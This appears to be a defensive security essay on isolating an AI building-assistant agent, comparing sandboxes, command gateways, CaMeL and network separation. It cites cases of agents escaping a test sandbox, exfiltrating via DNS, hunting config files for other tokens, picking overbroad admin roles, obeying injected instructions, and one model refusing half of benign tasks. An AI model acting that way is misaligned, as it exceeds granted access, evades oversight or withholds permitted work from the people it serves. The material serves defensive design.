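The weakest way to confine an agent's code is to run it in a scripting language with the dangerous functions removed. Many games run scripts in Lua, a small language made for embedding in other programs, and a developer can remove the functions that open files or network connections. The agent's script can then walk a character across a room but has no command for contacting a thermostat. This method adds hardly any delay, but programmers lose many ready-made libraries.

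The script still shares the game's process, memory and permissions. A flaw in the software that runs the scripts, or a dangerous function the developer forgot to remove, exposes everything the game can reach, including a bridge's token. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, thought that Lua and Python might support this kind of sandbox, but warned that components written in C, which doesn't prevent memory errors, might make it insecure.

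WebAssembly, a program format first made for web browsers, confines code more strictly. According to *Self-Hosted WebAssembly Runtime for Runtime-Neutral Checkpoint/Restore in Edge-Cloud Continuum* (2026), the software that runs a WebAssembly program checks its instructions before starting it, then checks that it stays within its own block of memory as it runs. The program can affect anything outside that memory only by calling functions that the host supplies. The agent's code therefore can't open a network connection unless the host supplies a function for doing so.

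The supplied functions run outside the enclosure, so a flaw in one of them can expose the host's process, as can a flaw in the WebAssembly software itself. Flaws inside the agent's program also remain, and *WADE* (2026) points out that an attacker can still corrupt the program's data and bypass its security checks.

The slowdown varies widely. *AndroWasm* (2026) puts systems that compile WebAssembly to machine code within a small factor of normal speed. On microcontrollers, the small chips in many simple devices, *Extending Lifetime of Embedded Systems by WebAssembly-based Functional Extensions Including Drivers* (2025) cites overheads from 1.14 to 36.15 times. Interpreters, which run instructions without compiling them, are typically more than ten times slower than normal.

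### On the host's kernel

An operating system can also restrict a program running on it. Namespaces limit what the program can see of the computer, for example by hiding the real network connections. A system-call filter blocks requests to the operating system that the program should never need to make.

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) uses such Linux features to sandbox AI agents. It blocks all files and network addresses except those the user has listed. Starting a program in the sandbox took about 5 ms longer than normal. A database handled 75,200 write requests per second inside the sandbox and 75,500 outside it, a difference within the usual variation. When the sandbox had to check the destination of every message, a round trip took 55 microseconds instead of 20, which nobody would notice while waiting for a language model. All ten of Wang and Zheng's checks on what the sandbox allowed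 and refused came out as intended. However, the program still uses the host's kernel, and they say the sandbox doesn't protect against flaws there.

A container packages a program with the files it needs and combines several of these restrictions. Docker is the best-known software for running containers. In Wang and Zheng's tests, Docker took roughly a quarter of a second to start a trivial command, about 44 times as long as their own tool, and the database ran at about 76% of its normal speed. The startup delay matters to a programmer whose agent runs dozens of short commands a minute, but hardly to a guide that starts once per visitor.

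Containers share the host's kernel too. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, count about 3,500 Linux kernel flaws published in the two years to May 2026. An attacker could use only some of them from inside a container, but one suitable flaw might be enough to take over the host. Settings can also weaken a container's isolation. Daytona, a container product they studied, started its containers in a "privileged" mode that switches off several of Docker's normal protections. An owner who hears that the guide "runs in a container" should therefore ask how the supplier has configured the container.

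### A kernel of its own

gVisor, a sandbox from Google, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. It runs as an ordinary program, intercepts most system calls and handles them itself, according to *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026). An attacker would usually have to break gVisor before even reaching a flaw in the host's kernel. Two sandboxes started from the same package may still read the same files on the host, and one could learn something about the other by timing its reads.

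*Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a set-up for healthcare agents, reports that gVisor adds 2 to 5 ms to each new connection and about 20 to 40% to sequential file reads. Neither overhead matters much there, because the language model takes 500 to 3,000 ms to respond. Compatibility may be a bigger problem. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) notes that gVisor lacks some system calls and so runs fewer programs than Docker.

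A small virtual machine imitates a whole computer, runs its own complete kernel, and relies on processor features to keep it separate from the host. *Trusted Container Extensions for Container-based Confidential Computing* (2022) explains that an attacker who breaks out of a container inside such a machine reaches only that machine. However, the host still supplies the processor, some of its kernel's functions, and the program that imitates the disk and other devices, and a flaw in any of these could let the attacker out.

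Wang and Zheng report that Firecracker, a widely used program for small virtual machines, takes about 100 ms to start. The second kernel also takes memory, and *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) says that most embedded devices can't spare the resources. A small heating controller probably can't either, though the lobby computer probably can. Some features may also stop working. *SideKernel* (2026) ran 23 tests of everyday capabilities on five sandboxes for coding agents. Two passed 19, including the paper's own, and the other three passed 12.

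Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested five products on one computer, using each product's default settings. Three of them show the main differences:

| | Daytona (container) | gVisor | E2B (small virtual machine, Firecracker) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel the agent's code sees | the host's | gVisor's | its own |
| System calls the isolating software may make to the host | no filter | 84 | 55 |
| Details of the host leaked, in 28 tests | 10 | 2 | 0 |
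| Published flaws in the isolating software, May 2024 to May 2026 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Flaws that could let code affect the host | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Nobody had published a complete escape using either of the Firecracker flaws. Another small virtual machine product, microsandbox, depends on software with no published flaws, but the paper found no public programme of automated testing for it and suggests that few people have probably looked. The paper doesn't rank the products overall. Of 14 kernel features that earlier attacks had used, gVisor left 5 within reach, E2B 7, Daytona 11 and arrakis, a virtual machine product, 12. In a virtual machine, many of these features belong to the virtual machine's own kernel, so the count doesn't directly measure danger to the host. But arrakis also gave ordinary programs access to a live virtualization device, which a safer default would have withheld.

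Developers of isolation software usually publish a fix on the day they announce a flaw, but the fix may take much longer to reach a product. For example, the self-hosted version of E2B had used the same version of Firecracker for 399 days. An owner should ask which version of the isolation software a supplier uses and who updates it.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a supposedly isolated security test escaped and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. This is evidence that an isolating layer can have a flaw its operators don't know about.

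### A separate computer

The strongest of these options is to give the guide its own computer. An attacker who takes over the guide's kernel then controls only that computer, unless a network or an account gives access to other systems. Graphics run at full speed, and no software needs rewriting. The owner has to pay for a second machine and keep it updated.

A separate computer protects very little if it shares a network with heating controllers that obey any sender, so the networks need to be divided too. Babcock and colleagues write that even complete physical disconnection doesn't protect the isolated computer or its monitoring software from tampering. They recommend combining different kinds of isolation so that one flaw doesn't defeat all of them. For the lobby, that could mean a small virtual machine on a separate computer.

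### Ways around the enclosure

Complete mediation means every action with an effect outside the enclosure has to pass a check. A sandbox restricts only the effects that pass through it. Even if the supplier runs the guide in a well-maintained small virtual machine, any of four common conveniences could give an attacker a way around it.

A mounted folder is a folder on the host that programs inside the enclosure can also open. If the supplier mounts the game's folder so that the guide can load its maps, the guide can also read a token stored there, as HomeAssistantMC's token is. Making the folder read-only stops changes but not copying. If the folder is writable and contains a script that the host runs every morning, an attacker can edit the script and the host will run the edited version the next time.

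The lobby screen needs a graphics processor to draw the building. Babcock and colleagues singled out graphics drivers as a risk because they are very complex and need low-level access to the hardware. Letting the agent use the graphics device directly may expose a large amount of privileged code that the rest of the enclosure was meant to keep out of its reach. It is safer to have a separate program draw the building and let the agent send it only text and a few fixed instructions, such as which room to highlight. The drawing program must display the text without ever running it as code.

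A new program usually inherits settings, called environment variables, from the program that started it. Developers often put passwords and access keys in them. If the facilities manager's monitoring software starts the guide, the guide may receive the key to the heating supplier's cloud service without anyone deciding to share it. An attacker can then use the key through any permitted outbound connection.

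A tool server outside the enclosure is the easiest of the four to overlook. The guide may have no network access except to a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server on the host, but if that server can change setpoints, the guide can change them too, using the server's permissions. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap of this kind in IronClaw, an agent program designed for security. When IronClaw calls a tool directly, it runs the tool inside WebAssembly and limits its access to a workspace folder and approved web addresses. Tools that it reaches through an MCP server don't get this protection.

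Network filters can also miss a route. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) cites OpenAI's September 2026 report of a research agent that reached an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that turns names into network addresses. The filter on the agent's sandbox didn't cover DNS traffic.

### Tests of real agent systems

Pirch and colleagues compare an agent with an operating system. The language model corresponds to an untrusted user and its tools to system calls, and the program around it should act like a kernel, enforcing the rules whatever the model outputs. They found that the four agents they studied often fell short of this. In all four, the checks on file access ran with the same privileges as the code that handled incoming text.

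The four were OpenClaw, a popular personal assistant that can run commands on its user's computer; IronClaw; Nanobot, which has a small core program; and NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a container with a network filter. The researchers mostly used the recommended settings, which for Nanobot meant turning on a sandbox that is off by default. They tried 16 attacks, through either a chat message or an add-on skill, and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

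| Target of the attacks | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The way the agent runs tools (2 attacks) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Separation between users and between tools (5) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Files, settings and secrets (5) | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Outgoing messages and web access (2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Logs and security audits (2) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| All (16) | 16 | 7 | 7 | 11 |

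Four attacks didn't apply to IronClaw and one didn't apply to Nanobot, so their totals look slightly better than they should. Sandboxing made a large difference to attacks on files, settings and secrets, but much less to the others. All four agents let one user obtain another user's data and could send messages to people they weren't supposed to contact. A lobby guide that handles every visitor in one process could also let one visitor obtain another's data.

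Commercial products had similar weaknesses in 2025. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two penetration tests, or authorised attempts to break into a system. One product was an assistant that reads fault reports on GitHub and proposes repairs to the software. The testers could hide instructions in a report so that the model received them but the developer's screen didn't show them. The assistant could run only commands from an approved list, but some of these could start other programs. The testers used one such command to open a connection from the assistant's container to their own server. From the container they could also read storage that held copies of other projects' code.

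The other product let customers design agents and supply their own Python code for them. Because it ran customers' code by design, isolation depended heavily on the container. The container placed no limits on outgoing connections and few on system calls. It also held security certificates and the addresses of internal services, and data from one session could remain in a later one. When the testers asked the language model for code that would open a remote connection, the model identified the code as potentially unsafe but still wrote and ran it.

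The assistant's developers had relied on cloud infrastructure that already hosted ordinary applications. The infrastructure's monitoring raised no alarm because the activity came from a trusted internal service. A building's monitoring could likewise fail to flag commands from the lobby computer. One team's tests of two products can't show how common these faults are, but they suggest that a company's normal review may miss them.

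### A default-deny set-up for the lobby guide

A default-deny configuration refuses everything that nobody has specifically allowed. The guide needs to receive visitors' words and room temperatures, send back replies and heating requests, and contact its language model. Tracekit Box, Ghosh's open-source system for running agents in Firecracker, has most of the parts for this. Adapted to the lobby, the rules could be:

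- The guide runs in a small virtual machine without a network card. It has no route to the local network, so it can't contact the heating controllers, other computers or a DNS server.
- One channel to the host carries visitors' words and temperatures in, and replies and heating requests out. The host hands each heating request to a command gateway, a separate program that passes on only what its rules allow.
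- Another channel leads to a proxy, a program on the host that makes outside connections for the guide. The proxy connects only to the model provider. It looks up the provider's address itself, refuses addresses on private networks even if someone has allowed them by mistake, and connects to the exact address it checked.
- The virtual machine stores no secrets. The guide sends a placeholder where the provider's access key should go, and the proxy inserts the real key only in requests to the provider.
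- Each visitor gets a fresh virtual machine. The original disk is read-only, and the host discards all changes when the session ends.
- If the proxy or the gateway fails, the guide loses that connection. It doesn't fall back to an unchecked one.

The fresh start removes malicious code and the false claim that someone approved 30 °C, but it also erases the guide's memory of returning visitors. If the owner wants the guide to remember names or preferences, a program outside the virtual machine should store them in fixed fields and not save whole conversations. The delay of about 100 ms is short compared with the time the model takes to answer, and the host can prepare the next machine in advance.

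Ghosh reports that his system passed all 13 of its end-to-end checks, including one to confirm that the agent's machine has no network interface. Automated tests with malformed input found nine faults, which he fixed. These are his own tests of an early version, which lacks an extra layer of confinement that Firecracker offers. An owner could build the same arrangement from other parts.

The proxy controls which services the guide can contact but doesn't check what the guide sends. Ghosh warns that a permitted service can pass data on if it fetches material for its users. Some model providers offer web search or connections to outside tool servers, and a hijacked guide could ask the provider to use them. The owner should turn these features off for the guide's account. The proxy can also limit which functions of the provider's service the guide may call, but only if it decrypts the traffic.

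A hobbyist can get much of the benefit with less work. HomeAssistantMC needs its token in the game's folder, so the agent should run somewhere else, in a container or on another computer, and join the game as an ordinary player. That container or computer then needs to allow connections only to the game server and the model provider. Code that the agent writes can't read the token unless it breaks into the game server, but the agent can still pull a lever in the game that someone has connected to the heating.

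## Which requests should the agent be allowed to make?

One of the lobby guide's jobs is to warm meeting rooms, so a channel for heating requests has to stay open however well the owner isolates the guide's code. A visitor who deceives the guide can use that channel without breaking the isolation. The owner therefore has to decide which requests the channel will accept.

### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its job requires. The guide needs to adjust setpoints by a degree or two in the meeting rooms that visitors use, but it doesn't need access to the boiler, the doors or the alarm limits. Chhabra and colleagues count agents with excessive privileges among the serious risks to organisations.

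Few people dispute the principle, but many drop it when it slows them down. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, can ask the user before it runs a command, but users can write rules that let certain commands run without asking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one such rule by June 2026. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed all commands and another 43% who allowed a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can run other commands.

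Agents also pick permissions that are too broad. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and an automatic check stopped it. An installer who asks an agent to connect the guide to the heating could end up with an account that has similarly broad access. The guide would work on the first try, so nobody would have a reason to check what else the account can do.

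### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. A game bridge with a broad access token is an example. Suppose a stranger on a Minecraft server pulls a lever that the owner has connected to a real lock through HomeAssistantMC. The mod sends the command with the owner's token, and Home Assistant finds the token valid and opens the lock. It can't refuse the stranger, because the mod sends the same token whoever pulls the lever. The lock also opens if the stranger persuades an agent to pull the lever.

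One remedy is a narrower token, such as the webhook token in the Luanti mod. Another is for the bridge to pass on who made the request, so that the building's side can apply that person's permissions and let a facilities manager do more than a visitor. This works only if the identity comes from something a visitor can't fake, such as a login, and not from a sentence typed into the chat.

Agents can confuse each other in the same way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that when one agent hands work to another, the second receives the task as if the user had written it, so the whole task looks authorised. Anthropic's checker therefore examines the task when it is delegated, while it can still be compared with the user's request. The article also describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. The agent had no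 hostile instructions and was trying to finish its job.

### Tool servers for BACnet

Several developers have published tool servers that let a language model work with BACnet equipment directly, and the servers differ in what they permit. *BACnet MCP Server* (version 0.4.0, September 2026) can read and write. *rusty-bacnet-mcp* (2026), by the developer jscott3201, can also do both but starts in read-only mode. *brick-bacnet-mcp* can only read.

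| | *BACnet MCP Server* | jscott3201's server | *brick-bacnet-mcp* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can read | any property on a device whose address it supplies | devices, their properties and the server's own configuration | devices, live values and a labelled map of the building's equipment |
| Can the agent write? | yes | only after the operator turns writing on | no |
| Login | optional | optional key for connections over HTTP | none |
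| Limits on what it writes | none described | planned | no writing to limit |

The write tool in *BACnet MCP Server* lets the agent choose the device address, the object on that device, the property and the new value, so an agent that is supposed to change the setpoint in meeting room 4 can also use it on the boiler. The server labels the tool as one that changes things, which lets the program running the agent ask for confirmation, but this label doesn't block any writes. By default, the server accepts connections only from programs on its own computer. If that computer is on the building's network, the server still becomes a confused deputy, because many controllers will carry out any command it sends.

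The server by jscott3201 has a safer default. It refuses every write until the operator changes one setting or starts it with a particular option. In the May 2026 version, however, enabling writes enabled them for every object the server could change. This doesn't suit the lobby guide, which needs to write to some objects but not all. The developer planned lists of permitted and forbidden objects, trial runs, a permanent log and a cap on priority. BACnet lets several programs command the same object at different priorities, and the highest priority wins, so a cap would stop an agent from overriding a fire-safety command.

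The first version of *brick-bacnet-mcp* is read-only to keep compliance simpler, but reading still has risks. The server labels each piece of equipment with standard terms, so an agent can ask for every air-handling unit in the building, and an attacker who controls the agent can do the same. Live readings may show which rooms are empty. The server also reads the description attached to each object, which could contain a prompt injection. The labels may also be incomplete, since the project's page calls a match rate of 30 to 50% normal on the first run.

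Some controllers can reject requests themselves. *Read and Write Properties*, documentation for a BACnet browsing program, notes that a device can accept or reject requests separately for each object and property. An owner can use this to lock the boiler's settings, but not the meeting-room setpoint, which the agent has to be able to change to do its job.

### The Model Hardware Standard

Anthropic has proposed the Model Hardware Standard, a common way for agents to operate physical devices of all kinds. It released the standard as a research preview on 27 August 2026, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard*. The first users are research laboratories and advanced manufacturers, and Anthropic plans to make the standard open source later.

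According to Anthropic's *Model Hardware Standard research preview*, each device gets a driver, a piece of software that translates between the computer and the hardware. The driver has simple commands for reading a value, such as a temperature, or writing one. The device's user adds facts missing from the code, such as the weight of a robot arm, by typing them in or answering an agent's questions. The driver uses this information to produce a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits will apply. Agents then control the device through MCP, typed commands or files of code.

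The reference file could help an agent avoid mistakes. For example, a thermostat's file might state that the setpoint is in degrees Celsius and must stay between 20 and 24. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives limits on a robot arm's speed and angles as examples of what the standard could record. But a limit protects against a compromised agent only if some component outside the agent rejects commands that break it. Anthropic writes that limits "will be enforced" without explaining which component enforces them, or how that component would stop an agent from changing the file. The announcement also doesn't mention logins or prompt injection. And if the user misremembers a limit when the agent asks, the driver could enforce the wrong one.

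On long tasks, an agent can chain commands for several devices in a code file, which then runs without the model reasoning about each step. In one test, Claude repeatedly adjusted a laser and checked the result through a camera, then wrote a script that aligned the laser with a single command. Such scripts are efficient, but approving the start of one doesn't check what it does, so each command needs checking as the script issues it. Learning by trial and error would also be less acceptable in an occupied building than on a laboratory bench.

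The partners' results come from laboratories. QuEra, which builds quantum computers, used an agent to develop a controller that restores a laser's frequency without human help 99.3% of the time. But Genentech's researchers had to explain to Claude that foaming samples were a physical problem, not a software bug, and Anthropic says that expert oversight is still necessary. The standard works with any device that has a programmable interface, which would include many building controllers, but none of the projects in the announcement involves a building's heating or doors.

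### A command gateway

The command gateway, which checks the guide's requests, should be the only program with the key to the heating system, so that the guide has no token to copy. It should also contain no language model, since an attacker could try to persuade that one too. For the lobby, an owner could have it handle each request in seven steps:

1. Identify the requester. The gateway works out who is asking from the channel the request arrives on, which belongs to the lobby screen. It ignores names and job titles in the message, so a visitor gains nothing by claiming to have the facilities manager's approval.
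2. Accept only a fixed format. A request contains a room from a list and a setpoint from nine permitted values: 20 °C, 20.5 °C and so on up to 24 °C. The gateway rejects everything else, including extra fields and explanations.
3. Check the device and range. The gateway finds the room's controller in its own table, so the agent never supplies an address. It reads the current setpoint and rejects a change of more than 0.5 °C.
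4. Limit the rate. Each room gets at most one change every 15 minutes. The count has to belong to the room, because every visitor gets a fresh virtual machine and a count kept for each session would start again with every visitor.
5. Set an expiry. The gateway discards a request that has waited longer than 30 seconds. An accepted change lasts two hours, after which the gateway restores the scheduled setpoint.
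6. Log the decision. The gateway records the requester, the request and its decision before sending anything, then reads the setpoint back and records that too. The guide can't edit the log.
7. Refuse by default. If the controller doesn't answer, the log is full or the room is missing from the table, the gateway refuses.

The fixed format matters because a list of forbidden commands is easy to get wrong. In one of the penetration tests by Eykholt and colleagues, the developers had let an assistant use a file-search command and blocked its "-exec" option, which starts other programs, but not "-ok", which can do the same. A gateway that recognises only a room and nine numbers gives an attacker much less to exploit.

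Refusals should also be short. The assistant in that test posted detailed feedback even when an attack failed, which would let an attacker improve the next attempt. The gateway need only tell the guide that the change isn't available, and it can record the reason in the log. After several refusals in a row, the gateway could stop taking requests from the lobby and alert the facilities manager. Claude Code does something similar, handing control back to the user after three consecutive refusals or 20 in a session.

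There is little public evidence about what building professionals would require. On the forum of Project Haystack, which develops standard labels for building data, a developer of agent controls asked what integrators, the companies that connect a building's systems, would want before trusting an agent with a setpoint. Habchi, who wrote *brick-bacnet-mcp*, assumed they would want fixed limits, a chance to approve each change and an easy way to undo it, but neither Habchi nor the developer is an integrator.

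If the gateway crashes after accepting a temporary change, nothing restores the schedule when the change expires unless the controller can do so itself. The gateway should therefore save its list of temporary changes on disk and deal with any that are overdue when it restarts.

### What a hijacked guide can still do

Suppose an attacker takes control of the guide and wants meeting room 4 as hot as possible. The setpoint is 22 °C, and nobody has changed it recently, so the gateway accepts the first step immediately.

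| Minutes since the first request | Setpoint |
|---|---|
| 0 | 22.5 °C |
| 15 | 23.0 °C |
| 30 | 23.5 °C |
| 45 | 24.0 °C |

The number of steps is the distance to the limit divided by the step size. The first step involves no waiting, so the time is:

steps = (24 − 22) / 0.5 = 4

time = (4 − 1) × 15 minutes = 45 minutes

After 45 minutes the gateway refuses any further increase. The room warms more slowly than the setpoint rises, so somebody may notice before it reaches 24 °C. The attacker can make the room cold in the same way, lowering the setpoint to 20 °C in 45 minutes.

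The attacker can also keep raising and lowering the temperature. A limit of one change every 15 minutes still allows 96 changes a day, which would annoy the people in the room and might wear out a valve. The expiry doesn't prevent this, because the guide can ask again. A daily cap of six changes per room would prevent it, but would sometimes refuse an honest visitor's request in the afternoon.

Inside these limits, the gateway can't distinguish an honest visitor from an attacker, because both can make the same request, such as raising the temperature by half a degree. Permission checks in general have this problem. *Bounded Agents* (2026) analyses cases from a test of such checks. In 14 of them (78%), the attacker's action was of the same type as the user's legitimate task, such as changing a scheduled payment. The limits therefore have to be tight enough that the owner can accept the consequences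 of the worst request they allow.

### A limit for the whole building

An assistant for a whole office might control 200 rooms. Suppose each room's heater draws an extra 1 kW when its setpoint goes up. A hijacked assistant can raise all 200 setpoints, and every request will pass the checks for its own room:

200 rooms × 1 kW = 200 kW

It can do this within seconds, because the 15-minute wait applies to each room separately and the first step needs no wait. If the heating is electric, an extra 200 kW could be expensive or overload part of the supply.

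The gateway therefore needs a limit for the building as well. For example, if the owner lets agents add at most 20 kW and each room can add 1 kW, no more than 20 rooms can be away from their scheduled setpoints at any time. The limit should also count rooms whose setpoints have been lowered. Otherwise an attacker could turn down 200 rooms and let the changes expire together, so that the heating came back on in all of them at once.

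The gateway has to process requests one at a time, or two that arrive together could both take the last place. If each floor has its own gateway, the gateways need a shared count or a fixed share each, such as 2 kW for each of ten floors. An attacker can still use up all 20 places, so that the gateway refuses people with cold rooms, but the owner can tolerate this more easily than 200 kW.

Least privilege deals with most of this for the lobby guide. If visitors use only six meeting rooms, the gateway's table should list only those six. A hijacked guide can then add no more than 6 kW, even if the building-wide limit fails.

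### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

A gateway limits the damage after an agent has chosen the wrong action. CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tries to prevent untrusted text from determining which actions the agent takes. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explain how it works.

A facilities manager might tell an agent to read the day's complaints and set every cold room to 22.5 °C. A planning model receives only the manager's request and writes a short Python program that fetches the complaints, extracts the room names and changes each setpoint. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the complaints and returns the names. An interpreter runs the program, tracks which values came from the complaints, and can check those values against the owner's policies before each tool call.

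If a complaint contains an instruction to unlock the front door, nothing happens, because the program has no step involving doors. But the complaint could name the server room as a cold room, and the program would then warm it. CaMeL's plan fixes which kinds of action the agent takes, but untrusted text can still supply the values for those actions, so a policy or a gateway has to check them.

CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, but in the lobby the user is a visitor, who may be the attacker. The owner can still use the idea by having a programmer write the plan in advance. The language model then only turns what the visitor said into a room and a setpoint, and ordinary code sends those to the gateway. This limits the guide to actions the programmer foresaw, but a guide with only one task probably doesn't need a planner.

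Peters-Gill and colleagues used two benchmarks to measure how many ordinary tasks agents could still complete. AssetOpsBench covers industrial equipment, with tasks such as finding the sensors that could reveal an overheating compressor in a chiller. MultiAgentDojo covers office work, banking, messaging and travel. In both, one agent divides the work among several others. "Joined" in the table means multi-CaMeL, the researchers' extension, which also protects messages between agents.

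| Model | Equipment tasks: no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Joined | Office and similar tasks: no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
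| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Most of these figures have a margin of error between 6 and 10 points. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 office and similar tasks although they contained no attack, perhaps because it recognised a security test. On the other 45, its completion rate was 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version. The researchers call the extra loss from joining the agents modest, which fits the average for equipment tasks, but GPT-4.1 lost 16 points on those tasks. An owner who wants to run a small model on the lobby computer should expect a larger loss than the strongest models showed.

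The security results were better. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases on average, ranging from none against GPT-5.5 to 36.1% against GPT-4.1. CaMeL in each agent cut the average to 0.2%, and multi-CaMeL cut it to zero. Each model faced 949 attacked tasks in each set-up. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that a zero success rate on this benchmark doesn't mean a model would resist attackers who adapt to it.

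When CaMeL was applied to agents individually, every attack that succeeded did so by passing from one agent to another. In one demonstration, a database of job applicants contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The agent reading the database and the agent in charge both handled the text safely as data. The agent in charge then included its summary in the message telling a third agent what to send, and the third agent treated the entire message as a trusted instruction. Multi-CaMeL prevents this by sending instructions and data in different fields, which an interpreter keeps separate.

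Many of the lost tasks failed because the planner had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. If a controller returns an unexpected error, an ordinary agent can try something else, but a CaMeL agent can take only the branches already in its program. Sometimes an agent that couldn't find the requested equipment or dates returned data for something similar, and the program continued with the wrong data. In a building, such an agent could heat room 21 because of a reading from room 12, even without an attacker.

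Other comparisons differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes its performance as comparable to that of unprotected agents. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival design, tested an adapted version of CaMeL and found that none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the rival. Since results depend heavily on the model and the adaptation, an owner would need to test CaMeL on the building's own tasks.

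Agents that work from the screen are harder still to protect this way. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner wrote a program covering everything it predicted might appear. These programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with about 4 for tasks with ordinary tools. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could still use a fake cookie notice to trigger the branch written for a real one. Similarly, a false thermometer on a game screen could get the heating turned up if the program does that whenever a room looks cold.

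### Asking a person

Having a person approve every change can work when changes are rare, but people who see many requests tend to stop reading them. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue. Its first article on auto mode reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests. By August 2026, the figure was 97%.

Anthropic also tested whether people notice dangerous permission requests. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused it early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. Anthropic ran the study to support its decision to replace most approvals with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake, so a facilities manager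 might well be more careful with a real building. But the decline over a session would be a problem for any manager who gets dozens of heating requests a day.

The automatic check isn't a substitute for the gateway either. It relies on a language model, and in an earlier test it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. Anthropic says the check can't replace careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure. The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to win approval. This part of the design would suit a building.

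A person who approves changes needs the same protection. The developers of the GitHub assistant that Eykholt and colleagues tested considered that anyone who tagged a fault report for the assistant had consented to everything it then did. The testers could hide instructions from that person, so they concluded that user approval isn't a reliable security boundary. For the lobby, the gateway should write the approval message itself from the checked fields: "Meeting room 4, from 24 °C to 25 °C, until 17:00, requested at the lobby screen". It should leave out the guide's explanation of why the visitor needs the change.

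People seem to examine plans more closely than single steps. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections were probably about taste, not safety, but the difference suggests that a building manager would do better to review the rules than each request. The manager could approve the temperature range, the list of rooms and the building-wide limit once, then review them every few months. The gateway would handle ordinary requests automatically and send the manager only exceptions, such as 25 °C for an elderly visitor or 30 rooms for a conference.

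Each approval should cover one exact command and expire within minutes. If the guide changes the room or the temperature after the manager has agreed, the gateway has to request a new approval. If the manager doesn't reply, the gateway rejects the command.

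## How should the networks be divided?

Through the command gateway, an attacker who takes over the lobby computer could get meeting room 4 to 24 °C at most, and only after 45 minutes. But if the lobby computer shares a network with the heating controllers, the attacker can bypass the gateway and send the room's controller a setpoint of 30 °C directly. The gateway's rules protect the heating only if the lobby computer has no other network route to the controllers.

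### What a BACnet controller accepts

BACnet/IP is the version of BACnet that runs over ordinary computer networks. A message that changes a setpoint specifies the object on the controller, the property to change, the new value and usually a priority. It has no field for a password or signature, so the controller has no reliable way to distinguish the supervisory server from a touchscreen in the lobby. Checking the sender's network address doesn't help much, because BACnet/IP uses UDP, which sends messages without first setting up a connection, and a sender can put a false address on a UDP message.

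An attacker without a list of controllers can find them by broadcasting a BACnet Who-Is request, which asks every device that receives it to identify itself. *A test environment for evaluating the cybersecurity of building automation* (Marek, Oberli and colleagues, 2025) gives a 12-byte example. Four bytes mark it as a BACnet/IP broadcast and give its length, six address it to all networks, and two identify it as a Who-Is request. A few lines of Python are enough to send it.

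Marek and colleagues built a test installation in Lucerne with 27 BACnet devices from several manufacturers, and in February 2025 they held an event where security experts attacked it. The experts found a way to inject system commands through a web interface, which could give an attacker full control of a device. They also found fixed passwords and secret keys in the devices' software, a way to read or delete protected files, and unprotected debugging connectors. Malformed BACnet messages could crash or disable a device. Marek and colleagues withheld the product names because some devices were still vulnerable, and they didn't say how many were affected, so the test can't show how common these flaws are. Still, an attacker who can reach a controller may be able to do more than change a setpoint.

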